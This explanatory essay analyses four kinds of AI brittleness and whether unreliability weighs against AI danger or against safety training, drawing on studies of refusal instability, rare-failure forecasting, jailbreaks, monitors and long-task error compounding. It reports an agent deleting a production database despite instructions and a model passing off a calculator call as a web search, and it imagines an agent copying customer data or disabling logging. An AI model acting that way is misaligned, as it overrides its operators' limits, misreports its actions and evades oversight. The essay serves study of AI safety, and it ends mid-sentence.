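# Four Kinds of Brittleness in Arguments About AI Risk

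## What "brittle" means and why the kind matters

In discussions of AI, a system is brittle if it tends to fail when something changes that should not matter. Sceptics of AI risk argue that a brittle system is too unreliable to be dangerous, since a harmful plan needs many things to go right. Others argue that the training that keeps such a system from doing harm can fail too, which makes the system unsafe. The symmetry claim combines these arguments by holding that capabilities (what a system can do when it tries) and safety behaviors (what its developers train it to do or not do to avoid harm) are equally brittle, so unreliability counts as much against danger as against safety.

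Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that the gap between what AI systems can do and how reliably they do it protects against a sudden AI takeover for now, but expects the gap to close. Nathan Witkin, in *AI's Reliability Gap*, expects unreliability to limit AI's effects well into the future. Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* concludes from much the same unpredictability that guiding AI by human values is not a feasible safety goal. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, calls them "dishonest, unpredictable, and potentially dangerous". *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives AI systems' sloppy and oversold work as a reason not to hand safety research over to them. One reader replied by asking why the same sloppiness would not spoil a takeover plan.

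"Brittle" covers at least four failures with different causes, and writers often treat them as one. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, for example, criticizes AI systems in a single sentence for being inconsistent, being vulnerable to manipulative prompts, and struggling with tasks unlike their training data. One model may have all three problems, but it can improve on any of them without improving on the others, and how often it contradicts itself is poor evidence of how well it would withstand an attack.

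### Models, agents and training

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next fragment, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

Developers train a model rather than writing its rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that in pre-training, they expose the model to billions or trillions of examples and adjust the strength of its internal connections when it makes mistakes. They then refine the result in post-training, often by rewarding outputs they want and penalising those they don't. Safety training is the part of post-training aimed at safety behaviors, such as refusing a dangerous request or staying within given permissions.

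An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a memory and a command line, together with software that calls the model repeatedly as it works towards a goal. A run is one attempt by a system at one task, from start to finish.

Training reduces a model's average error over many examples. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that a model can have a very low average error and still produce terrible outputs on a small set of rare inputs, because those inputs hardly affect the average.

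### Four kinds, by what changes

Run-to-run variation appears when someone repeats a run without changing anything. A coding agent fixes a bug on Monday and, with identical files and instructions, breaks the program on Tuesday. A chatbot refuses ninety-nine times to explain how to make a poison, then explains it the hundredth time.

Error compounding appears as the number of steps grows. An agent that fills in a single invoice correctly almost every time will probably make a mistake somewhere in a batch of five hundred. In a similar safety failure, an agent told to ask before deleting a file asks the first forty times, then deletes the next one without asking.

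In a distribution-shift failure, the setting changes, but nobody changed it to cause trouble. The "distribution" is the range of situations the system met in training. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of an agent that can handle "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan", and one that fails when a database returns its columns differently. A safety behavior could fail this way if an assistant kept customers' addresses private in a chat window but disclosed them once its owner connected it to e-mail.

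Adversarial fragility is failure on inputs that someone searched for in order to make the system fail. For example, a job applicant hides a line of white text in a CV, and the screening model ranks that CV first. Or a user rewords a forbidden request until the model complies, which is known as a jailbreak.

Writers blur the boundary between shift and attack more than any other. A jailbreak prompt is usually an unfamiliar input too, and the essay *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* argues that the refusal does not carry over because the prompt lies outside the range of the safety training. That may well be the cause, but how much harm follows depends on who picks the input. An accidental change of setting does damage in proportion to the share of new inputs on which the system fails, whereas an attacker needs only one such input. Rabanser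 and colleagues accordingly measure only natural variation and accidental faults, not attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise treats unintended failures and deliberate attacks under separate headings.

### A shared notation

Let $f(x, r, n)$ equal 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds, where $x$ is the input (the request and whatever else the system receives), $r$ is the random draw, and $n$ is the number of steps the task needs. Averaging over $r$ gives $p(x, n)$, the chance of failure on that input at that length. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same quantity, called "elicitation probability", the chance that a given query produces a given unwanted output.

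| Kind | What changes | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run variation | only $r$ | the spread of outcomes over draws, $p(1-p)$ |
| Error compounding | $n$ | how fast $p(x, n)$ grows with $n$ |
| Distribution-shift failure | the set that inputs come from, $D$ to $D'$ | the average of $p$ over $D'$, compared with its average over $D$ |
| Adversarial fragility | $x$, at an opponent's choice | the largest $p$ over $A$, the set of inputs within the opponent's reach |

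The spread $p(1-p)$ is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1, so a system that always fails is perfectly consistent. The consistency score of Rabanser and colleagues has the same property. They compute $(2p-1)^2$, which equals $1 - 4p(1-p)$, for each task and then average over tasks. A task the system completes half the time scores 0, and one it always fails scores 1. Consistency makes a system easier to predict, but it isn't good on its own.

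Adversarial fragility depends heavily on $A$. Someone who can only type into a chat window can reach fewer inputs than someone who can also plant text in the web pages an agent reads, so a claim that a model "resists attacks" means little without a description of what the attacker can do.

The notation also makes it easier to see when two kinds of brittleness change together. Researchers at the AI developer Anthropic split the errors of reasoning models into a systematic part, which recurs from run to run, and an incoherent part, which varies between runs. As tasks got harder and the reasoning longer, the incoherent part came to dominate. In this notation, the spread over $r$ made up a growing share of the error as $n$ rose. A long task can therefore suffer from both compounding and variation, and a single success rate can't distinguish them.

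### One input in a million

Suppose a model fails every time on exactly one input in a million and never on the others. Its average failure rate is 0.000001, and its run-to-run variation is zero. A tester who tries a thousand inputs at random has a 99.9% chance of seeing no failure. The system is excellent by almost any ordinary standard, but the largest failure probability $p$ over the inputs is 1, so somebody who finds the bad input can make the model fail as often as they like. If the failure is an answer to a dangerous question, the safety training has stopped everyone except people who search for a way around it, and they are the people it most needed to stop.

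Sheer volume can expose the same flaw without any attacker. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the simple rule that expected failures equal the number of queries times the chance of failure per query. Test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, as Jones and colleagues note, while deployed models process billions a day. At one billion a day, the model in the example would fail about a thousand times daily. Jones and colleagues write the chance of at least one failure in $m$ queries as

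$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{m} \bigl(1 - p(x_i)\bigr),$$

which creeps towards 1 as $m$ grows even if every $p(x_i)$ is tiny.

A second model might fail one time in ten on every input. Its average failure rate would be a hundred thousand times higher than the first model's, and most customers would reject it. But no input would be worse than any other, so an attacker would gain nothing by searching for a special wording. Which model is more brittle depends on the kind of brittleness meant.

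Real systems can also be robust in one way and brittle in another, though the types of brittleness separate less neatly. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models on two sets of tasks, one for general assistants and one for simulated customer service, with five repetitions of each task. Most of the models coped well when the researchers injected tool errors or changed data formats, but they often failed to repeat their successes, and some did worse when the instructions were paraphrased. Larger models were generally more robust to changes, but smaller ones were often as consistent from run to run or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of going about a task. The study used only two benchmarks and covered only some of the changes that agents meet in use, but its results are enough to rule out treating reliability as a single number.

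### Three questions to ask of each kind

A kind of brittleness can help the sceptics, their opponents or neither, depending on whether it affects capabilities and safety behaviors at similar rates, whether anyone can notice the error and undo it, and how much harm a failure does.

Experiments can address the question about rates. In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, Choi and Kwon (2026) gave 12 models 351 safety dilemmas and, as a control, 200 commonsense questions, then added to each item a short update that changed the right answer. In one example, the usual safe choice is to leave a running process alone, but in the update the process turns out to be encrypting a file server. Models that had chosen correctly before the update kept their old answer afterwards 32.4% of the time on average for the safety items, compared with 15.1% for the commonsense items. Every model did worse on the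 safety items, by margins ranging from under one percentage point to more than 55.

So the symmetry claim is false for this change of setting on these multiple-choice items. The models kept following a cautious rule after it had stopped being the safe one. That is a real defect in a safety behavior, but people usually fear nearly the opposite, that a model will drop a rule it ought to keep. Choi and Kwon also stress that nobody was attacking the models.

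Such comparisons can mislead when a model lacks the skill to do harm. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, gave agents harmful tasks of rising difficulty and found that some appeared safer on the harder ones. Those tasks exceeded the agents' planning ability, and the resulting breakdowns looked like refusals. A fair test of the symmetry claim has to use tasks that the system could complete if it tried, and has to define failure beforehand. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue more generally that a reliability claim needs a defined failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence, and that the evidence is no longer valid when the conditions change. They also count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and passes the matter to a human, whereas a benchmark that scores only finished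 tasks would record a failure.

Even if two kinds of failure were equally common, one could be more serious than the other. Pan and colleagues want failures to stay detectable, limited in severity and recoverable, and failures in ordinary programming often meet all three conditions. When a test fails, the agent tries again, and the first attempt leaves no trace. Rabanser and colleagues observe that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability partly because a person reviews the output before it takes effect. But a model cannot take back a dangerous recipe once it has given it out. The seriousness of a mistake also depends on who notices it. An agent carrying out a harmful plan may be able to repair a mistake it spots itself, but if a security team spots the mistake, the plan may be over.

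Averages also hide how much harm each failure does. Rabanser and colleagues keep their safety measure out of the overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would otherwise get a respectable score. In one incident they cite, a coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, which is worse than a thousand badly formatted reports.

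The sceptics' argument depends on how much a failure sets back whoever attempts the harm. Suppose a harmful action succeeds one time in ten. If the first failure leads to discovery and ends the attempts, the chance of success stays at 10%. If failures are no setback and each try is independent, 22 tries give about a 90% chance of at least one success.

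## Different results from the same input

Retrying a failed task helps an agent only if the result can change from one try to the next. Likewise, repeating a refused request can work only if the agent doesn't refuse every time. The argument about brittleness therefore depends partly on how much outcomes vary when the input stays the same, and on whether skills and refusals vary similarly.

### Where the variation comes from

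The random draw between possible next fragments of text, or tokens, depends on scores that the model gives them. The software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous and only two opening words are in play, "Sorry" and "Sure", with "Sorry" ahead by 7 points. At a temperature of 1, "Sure" comes up about 0.09% of the time. At 0.5 it comes up about once in 1.2 million. At zero the software simply takes the highest-scoring token, and "Sure" never comes up. An early token can decide the whole answer, because the model computes each later token from the ones before it.

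A temperature of zero should therefore give the same text every time, but it often doesn't. Computers round their numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if it adds from left to right, and to 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. The chips that run language models do many such sums in parallel. Rabanser and colleagues list rounding, the number of other requests on the server and the scheduling of work on the chip as sources of variation that remain at temperature zero. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and the two texts diverge from that point.

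### At least one success, or nothing but successes

Researchers summarise repeated runs with two measures that are easy to confuse. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If a run fails with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, then for a single task

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - p^k, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = (1-p)^k,$$

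and the figure for a benchmark is the average over its tasks.

Two agents can each succeed on half of all runs in different ways. One might have a 50% chance on every task. The other might always succeed on a third of the tasks, always fail on a third, and have a 50% chance on the rest. Running each task five times can reveal this difference, but running each task once cannot.

| Agent | Single run | pass@5 | pass^5 |
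|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance on every task | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| A third always, a third never, a third at 50% | 50% | 66% | 34% |

The difference between the agents' scores grows with more runs. As k increases, the coin-flipping agent's pass@k approaches 100% and its pass^k approaches 0%, whereas the mixed agent can never get above 67% on pass@k or below 33% on pass^k.

At least one well-studied agent looked much more like the mixed case. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the evaluation organisation METR, describes how an agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, around the length at which the agent succeeded half the time. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks were exact coin flips, which task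 it got would account for two thirds of the variance in its results, and luck for the other third. Luck's true share may be somewhat higher, because METR launches only six runs per task, which can miss occasional failures. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task will pass all six runs more than half the time. Even so, much of the variation behind the 50% success rate comes from differences between tasks.

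An agent like this one can do certain kinds of step nearly every time, so run-to-run variation would hardly affect a plan made up only of those steps. This weakens one version of the sceptics' argument, which is that an agent that "only works half the time" will soon fail at any long plan. But the agent would have to know which steps it can do reliably, and agents are not very good at that.

### Consistency has lagged behind capability

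The broadest measurements of both things come from Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic dating from early 2024 to mid-2026. Their twelve measures cover four areas: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a general-assistant benchmark, that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. They used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

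The five runs of each task used temperature zero where the provider allowed it. Users can't set the temperature for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, so those ran at the provider's defaults. The outcome-consistency score, $(2p-1)^2$ averaged over tasks, slightly overstates how consistent an erratic agent is, because with only five runs, a task with a 50% chance of success scores 0.2 on average rather than 0.

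Outcome consistency was still low for every model. The agents usually chose the same types of action from one run to the next but took them in a different order, and the amount of text and computing they used varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Across GAIA's three levels of difficulty, a model's consistency usually either rose steadily or fell steadily as tasks got harder. Tasks of middling difficulty were therefore not usually the least consistent, as they would be if easy tasks always succeeded and hard ones always failed.

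As models became more capable, their robustness, calibration and compliance with safety constraints tended to improve, but their consistency often did not. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability rose less than their accuracy. Over the two years of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely changed on GAIA.

An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Calibration can improve without the agent learning to tell its successes from its failures, since an agent that reports 60% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated if it succeeds on 60% of them. On GAIA, agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures had not noticeably improved, and in some of the newest models it had got worse. An agent that is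 bad at this would struggle to make a plan using only the steps it can do every time.

Compliance improved while consistency at ordinary tasks hardly did. This is some reassuring evidence against the symmetry claim, but it is limited because the study defines safety narrowly. In customer service, the agent had to avoid unauthorised changes, charge and refund the right amounts, verify the customer's identity, and not let the customer talk it round the policy. By far the most common violation was getting an amount wrong, which is a failure of skill. A better model would probably make fewer such mistakes whether or not its safety training had improved. Rabanser and colleagues exclude value alignment (whether a system's goals match what people want) as well as attacks, and they warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing the wrong goals.

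The sample is also small for measuring rare events. Twenty-six tasks run five times each make 130 runs, and an agent that broke no rules in 130 independent runs could still have a true violation rate of about 2%. Another language model judged the violations, and the researchers tried only one set of surrounding software per benchmark. The finding that consistency lags is better supported than any conclusion about how safe the agents are.

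### Random errors and wrong goals

If an AI system's errors were mostly random, one of the main fears about AI would look less likely, namely that a capable system will steadily pursue a goal its developers did not intend. This fear lay behind the split between systematic and incoherent errors that Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, made at Anthropic. They call the systematic part bias and the incoherent part variance:

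$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

If a model picks the same wrong option every time, its error is all bias, but if it picks B, then A, then D, its error includes a good deal of variance. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It ranges from 0, when the model repeats the same errors every time, to 1, when none of the error is systematic.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions about AI risk, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. In the science and general-knowledge tests, each sample also came with different worked examples in the prompt, so part of the variance there comes from changes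 in the input rather than run-to-run variation.

Incoherence grew with longer reasoning and more actions in every setting. Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample when asked about being disconnected. Because harder questions also take longer, the researchers also compared samples with longer and shorter reasoning on the same question. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but the longer samples were considerably more incoherent. This doesn't quite prove that long reasoning causes the inconsistency, because some questions may have more wrong answers that a long argument can make plausible than a short one can, which would be a property of the questions. But the correlation held for both coding and safety questions, which is some evidence that this kind of variation affects skills and safety behaviors together.

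The results on model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy general-knowledge questions became less incoherent, while on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose, with a lot of noise. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at doing so consistently. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, except when developers reward a wrong goal by mistake, where they expect bias to dominate.

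In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the forum writer RobertM objected that this measure reveals little about danger. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent, even though it hardly ever makes an error and could be a superb planner. A broken program that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent.

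A short calculation supports him. If a failure scores 1 and a success scores 0, a system that fails a test with probability $p$ has an average score of $p$. Its squared bias is $p^2$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$. These add up to $p$, so the share of variance is $1-p$. A system that fails once in a thousand runs therefore has an error-incoherence of 99.9% just because it fails rarely. But by the same arithmetic, a harder test with a higher $p$ should have a lower share of variance. Hägele and colleagues found that the share rose on tasks that needed more reasoning and action, so the definition alone does not explain their finding about length.

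One of the paper's authors conceded part of the point in the discussion under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. The author distinguished three things that people call coherence: whether errors agree across samples, how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single transcript fit together. The paper measures only the first. The author also agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment, and the team revised its summary and adopted the narrower term. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, defended the paper's substance in a separate reply. He said he would much rather have RobertM's imaginary model than one dominated by bias, because any wrong goal it pursued would differ between instances and probably from moment to moment.

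That defence depends mostly on its second half, which the experiments support least. An agent might misbehave in two runs out of a hundred, copying customer data to an outside account in one and disabling the logging system in the other, and work competently to the end both times. Measured across runs, these failures are almost all variance. But within each run the agent consistently pursues one goal, and the other ninety-nine runs don't undo the harm to the customer whose data it copied. Differences between runs would hinder a scheme that needed many copies of a model to want the same thing (a later section covers failures that copies share), but would do little to hinder one that a single run could finish. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* makes the related complaint that a single number for incoherence lumps together failures with different causes and remedies.

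### Why reruns help a skill and undermine a refusal

Even if the symmetry claim held for run-to-run variation, so that skills and refusals failed equally often per run, the consequences would differ because people use them in different ways.

A programmer whose agent fixes a bug half the time can run it five times and keep a version that passes the tests. The right measure here is pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, which is 97%. Rerunning the agent this way requires a checker that can tell good results from bad ones, and the checker's accuracy limits how much rerunning helps. Suppose an agent succeeds 10% of the time, and its checker approves every good result but also 5% of the bad ones. If the agent keeps trying until a result is approved, that result will be wrong 31% of the time, however many attempts it makes. Mathematical proofs and program code have good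 checkers. There is usually no good way to check a persuasive lie or an attack on a power station except by trying it on the target.

Averaging can sometimes replace the checker. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the probabilities o4-mini gave across several samples for the same science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of samples, but bias did not change. They note that this is impractical for agents that act in the world, because an agent usually cannot undo its actions and start again.

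A refusal has to hold every time, so its measure is pass^k. Take a harmful act with a 0.1% chance per run. The chance that it happens at least once in 5,000 independent runs is

$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 0.993,$$

or 99%. A safety behavior that works 99.9% of the time sounds far more reliable than a coding agent that works half the time, but five runs are enough to make the coding agent dependable and 5,000 are enough to make the harmful act almost certain. To keep the chance of even one such act below 1% over 5,000 runs, developers would need a rate of about two in a million.

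This calculation assumes that every run independently has a 0.1% chance of producing the harm. If instead one request in a thousand always produced it and the rest never did, the same figure would hold for 5,000 different requests but not for 5,000 repeats of one request. The difference matters most when someone keeps retrying one forbidden request, a case covered later under attacks.

Developers can also use a checker for safety. A monitor that blocks 99% of harmful acts before they take effect would cut the rate in the example to one in 100,000, and the chance of at least one harmful act in 5,000 runs to about 5%. The monitor has to stop each act before it does harm, whereas a programmer can usually take time to test code. Sceptics can fairly answer that one harmful act is seldom a catastrophe. A high pass@k is little help to a plan with many steps that must each succeed on the first attempt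 while somebody is watching, so variation is a real obstacle to such a plan.

### Refusals that change between samples

Refusals vary in practice, at least in small models. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model.

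Much of this variation comes from temperature. Labels changed between seeds for roughly 13% to 24% of requests at temperature 1, and for 5% to 12% at temperature 0. Some of the changes at temperature 0 come from numerical effects, and others come from the judge, which occasionally gave different labels to the same text.

Stability varied by type of request. Requests for copyrighted material were by far the least stable, with fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agreeing for 89% of them. None of the requests about self-harm were that unstable, though there were only 15 of them. Refusals seem to vary mainly when it is unclear whether the request is harmful, so a rate of 18% to 28% shouldn't be read as the chance of getting instructions for a bomb. Larsen tested only harmful requests, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same models change their answers to harmless ones, or whether refusals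 are less stable than skills.

Twenty samples would also probably miss a failure that occurs once in a thousand. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) took 10,000 samples per request from five small open models, using 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak wording. The table shows the share of requests that drew a harmful answer when the software always chose the top-scoring token, and the share that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples at temperature 1.

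| Model | Harmful answer in a single top-scoring response | At least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe when tested once on each question, but differ by ten percentage points after 10,000 samples. Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B are about as safe as those two in the single test, but much safer under repeated sampling. So testing models only once on each question can hide large differences between them.

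The right-hand column depends heavily on the automated judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a request would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. The gap between the models suggests that they really do differ, but the exact percentages are less certain. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording of a request could shift its chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so even a careful estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the chance for another.

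These models are small, and larger commercial ones may refuse more consistently. Even so, a short test can miss rare failures in any model that samples its answers.

### Forecasting what a test is too small to find

Developers cannot sample a new model as often as the public will, so Jones and colleagues tried to predict rare failures from the near misses in a small test. Where they could, they directly measured each request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the harmful answer, rather than waiting for that answer to appear. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests.

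It grows in a fairly regular way. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds. Over the range they studied, the logarithm of $Q(n)$ follows a power law:

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-b},$$

with constants $C$ and $b$ that depend on the model and the behavior. Some invented numbers show how the forecast works. Suppose a test of 1,000 requests shows that the riskiest 1% have at least a one in $10^8$ chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest 0.1% at least one in $10^6$. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6, for a tenfold rise in $n$. It should fall by another quarter with each further factor of ten, to 4.5 for the riskiest request in 10,000 and to about 3.4 for the riskiest in 100,000. That last request would draw the harmful answer about once in 2,400 tries, although nothing in the test came anywhere near that rate. In practice the researchers fit the line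 to the ten highest-risk requests in the test.

They tested the method on Claude 3 and 3.5 models, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk in 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. The method also worked on non-adversarial multiple-choice questions about seeking power and avoiding shutdown. In the experiments on dangerous substances, the total risk could be high even though no single request was likely to succeed.

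A factor of ten is a wide margin, but an estimate with that margin is much better than the false comfort of a test with no failures. The estimate has two weaknesses. It depends on ten requests, which would change with a different test set, and it assumes that the public will send the same mix of requests as the testers did. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) supports the second concern. It studied a rare behavior, in which the model consumes extreme amounts of computing resources, in ten open models and two frontier models. The estimated chance of this behavior varied substantially with both the mix of prompts and the model.

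OpenAI gets a realistic mix of prompts by taking recent ChatGPT conversations, removing the old model's reply and having the new model write one in its place, as described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), argues that most evaluations before release cover too little, use unrepresentative prompts and are recognisable to the model as tests. The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations and predicted the rates of 20 kinds of undesired behavior, such as lying about the use of tools. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst were off by a factor of about ten. The simulation would also have revealed, before release, one model's unexpected habit of using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting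 the action as a web search.

However, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and recommends adversarial testing and targeted searches for those. At a billion messages a day, a behavior just below that rate would occur nearly 5,000 times daily.

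## Errors that build up over long tasks

OpenAI uses simulated conversations to predict how often a model misbehaves per message. An agent on a long task may take thousands of actions, so even a small chance of error at each one can make at least one failure very likely. Sceptics' simplest mathematical argument against dangerous long plans is that compounding errors would probably make them fail, but by the same mathematics, an agent may also break a safety rule that it has to follow at every step.

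### The basic argument and its assumptions

Suppose an agent makes a mistake at each step with probability $e$, that the mistakes are independent, and that a single one ruins the task. The chance of getting through one step is $1-e$, the chance of getting through two is $(1-e)^2$, and the chance of getting through all $n$ is

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-e)^n \approx \exp(-en).$$

With a 1% error rate per step, the agent finishes 90% of 10-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and about one in 23,000 1,000-step tasks. It succeeds half the time on tasks of about $0.69/e$ steps, where $e$ is the error rate, or 69 steps here. Small improvements in accuracy are therefore very valuable. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent do tasks ten times as long with the same success rate.

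Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, applied this formula to language models in talks he gave in 2023. He argued that each token has some chance $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable answers, so the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens stays acceptable shrinks exponentially with $n$. He concluded that models that generate text one token at a time could not be made factual or non-toxic without a major redesign. His argument was an early form of the symmetry claim because it predicted that accuracy and good behavior would decay together.

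The argument holds only if every mistake is final, but many can be corrected. A model that writes out its working can correct a wrong sum two lines later. If it corrects a share $c$ of its mistakes, the error rate that matters falls from $e$ to $e(1-c)$. Errors in most tokens are also harmless, such as "big" in place of "large". In an answer of 1,000 tokens with an error rate of 0.1% per token, the chance of no errors is 37%, but if only 50 of those tokens can spoil the answer, the chance that no error spoils it is 95%.

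Mistakes are also not independent. Suppose that in one run out of ten the agent misunderstands the task and then gets 1% of its steps wrong, while it makes no mistakes in the other nine. Its average error rate is again 0.1% per step, yet it completes 90% of its 1,000-step tasks, because the errors all fall in the same few runs.

The formula still works if $e$ counts only the mistakes that matter and are never fixed. But then we can't infer $e$ from the rate of wrong tokens, and LeCun's conclusion needs separate evidence that $e$ must stay high. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens during a task and succeeds half the time has an effective error rate of about seven in a million per token, and whether agents can do that is an empirical question.

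### How METR measures success on longer tasks

Most of the evidence comes from METR's time horizons. METR pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and an automatic scorer marks each run. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, which in the notation of Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, is

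$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t,$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a human a time $t$. A more able agent has a higher $\alpha$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls with length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labor that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. The note corrects a common misreading of the horizon as the time an agent can work on its own. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. A long task, in METR's sense, is a coherent piece of work that nobody could easily split up, such as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new problem. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.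 So the horizon doesn't directly measure how well an agent would handle a clerk's batch of 500 invoices, even though the $(1-e)^n$ formula fits that case best.

### A half-life for agents

METR chose the logistic curve because it fits the data, and the curve offers no explanation of why longer tasks fail more. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed one. In Ord (2025), *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, he suggested that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of a task, given that it has not failed yet, is always the same. (The minutes are those a human would need.) If $T_{50}$ is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

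$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

This is the $(1-e)^n$ formula with minutes in place of steps. Radioactive decay follows the same law, which is why Ord calls the 50% horizon a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's, so by the 50% threshold it can "do" a one-day task but not a two-day one.

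The model also predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about a seventieth, and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which is within the margin of error.

Ord found that his curve fitted the agents about as well as METR's did, with one adjustable number instead of two. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) later applied both curves to mathematical programming problems, and both gave much the same ranking of the models. If the hazard is constant, the most likely reason is that a long task consists of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

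METR's human testers did not fit this pattern. They succeeded on about half of the 90-minute tasks, so a constant hazard would imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours. Their actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, but he also pointed out that pooling testers of different ability would produce a similar curve even if each tester had a constant hazard.

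### Hazard falls as the task goes on

Ord has since changed his mind. Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in the study of survival times that lets the hazard rise or fall. With the 50% horizon written in, the curve is

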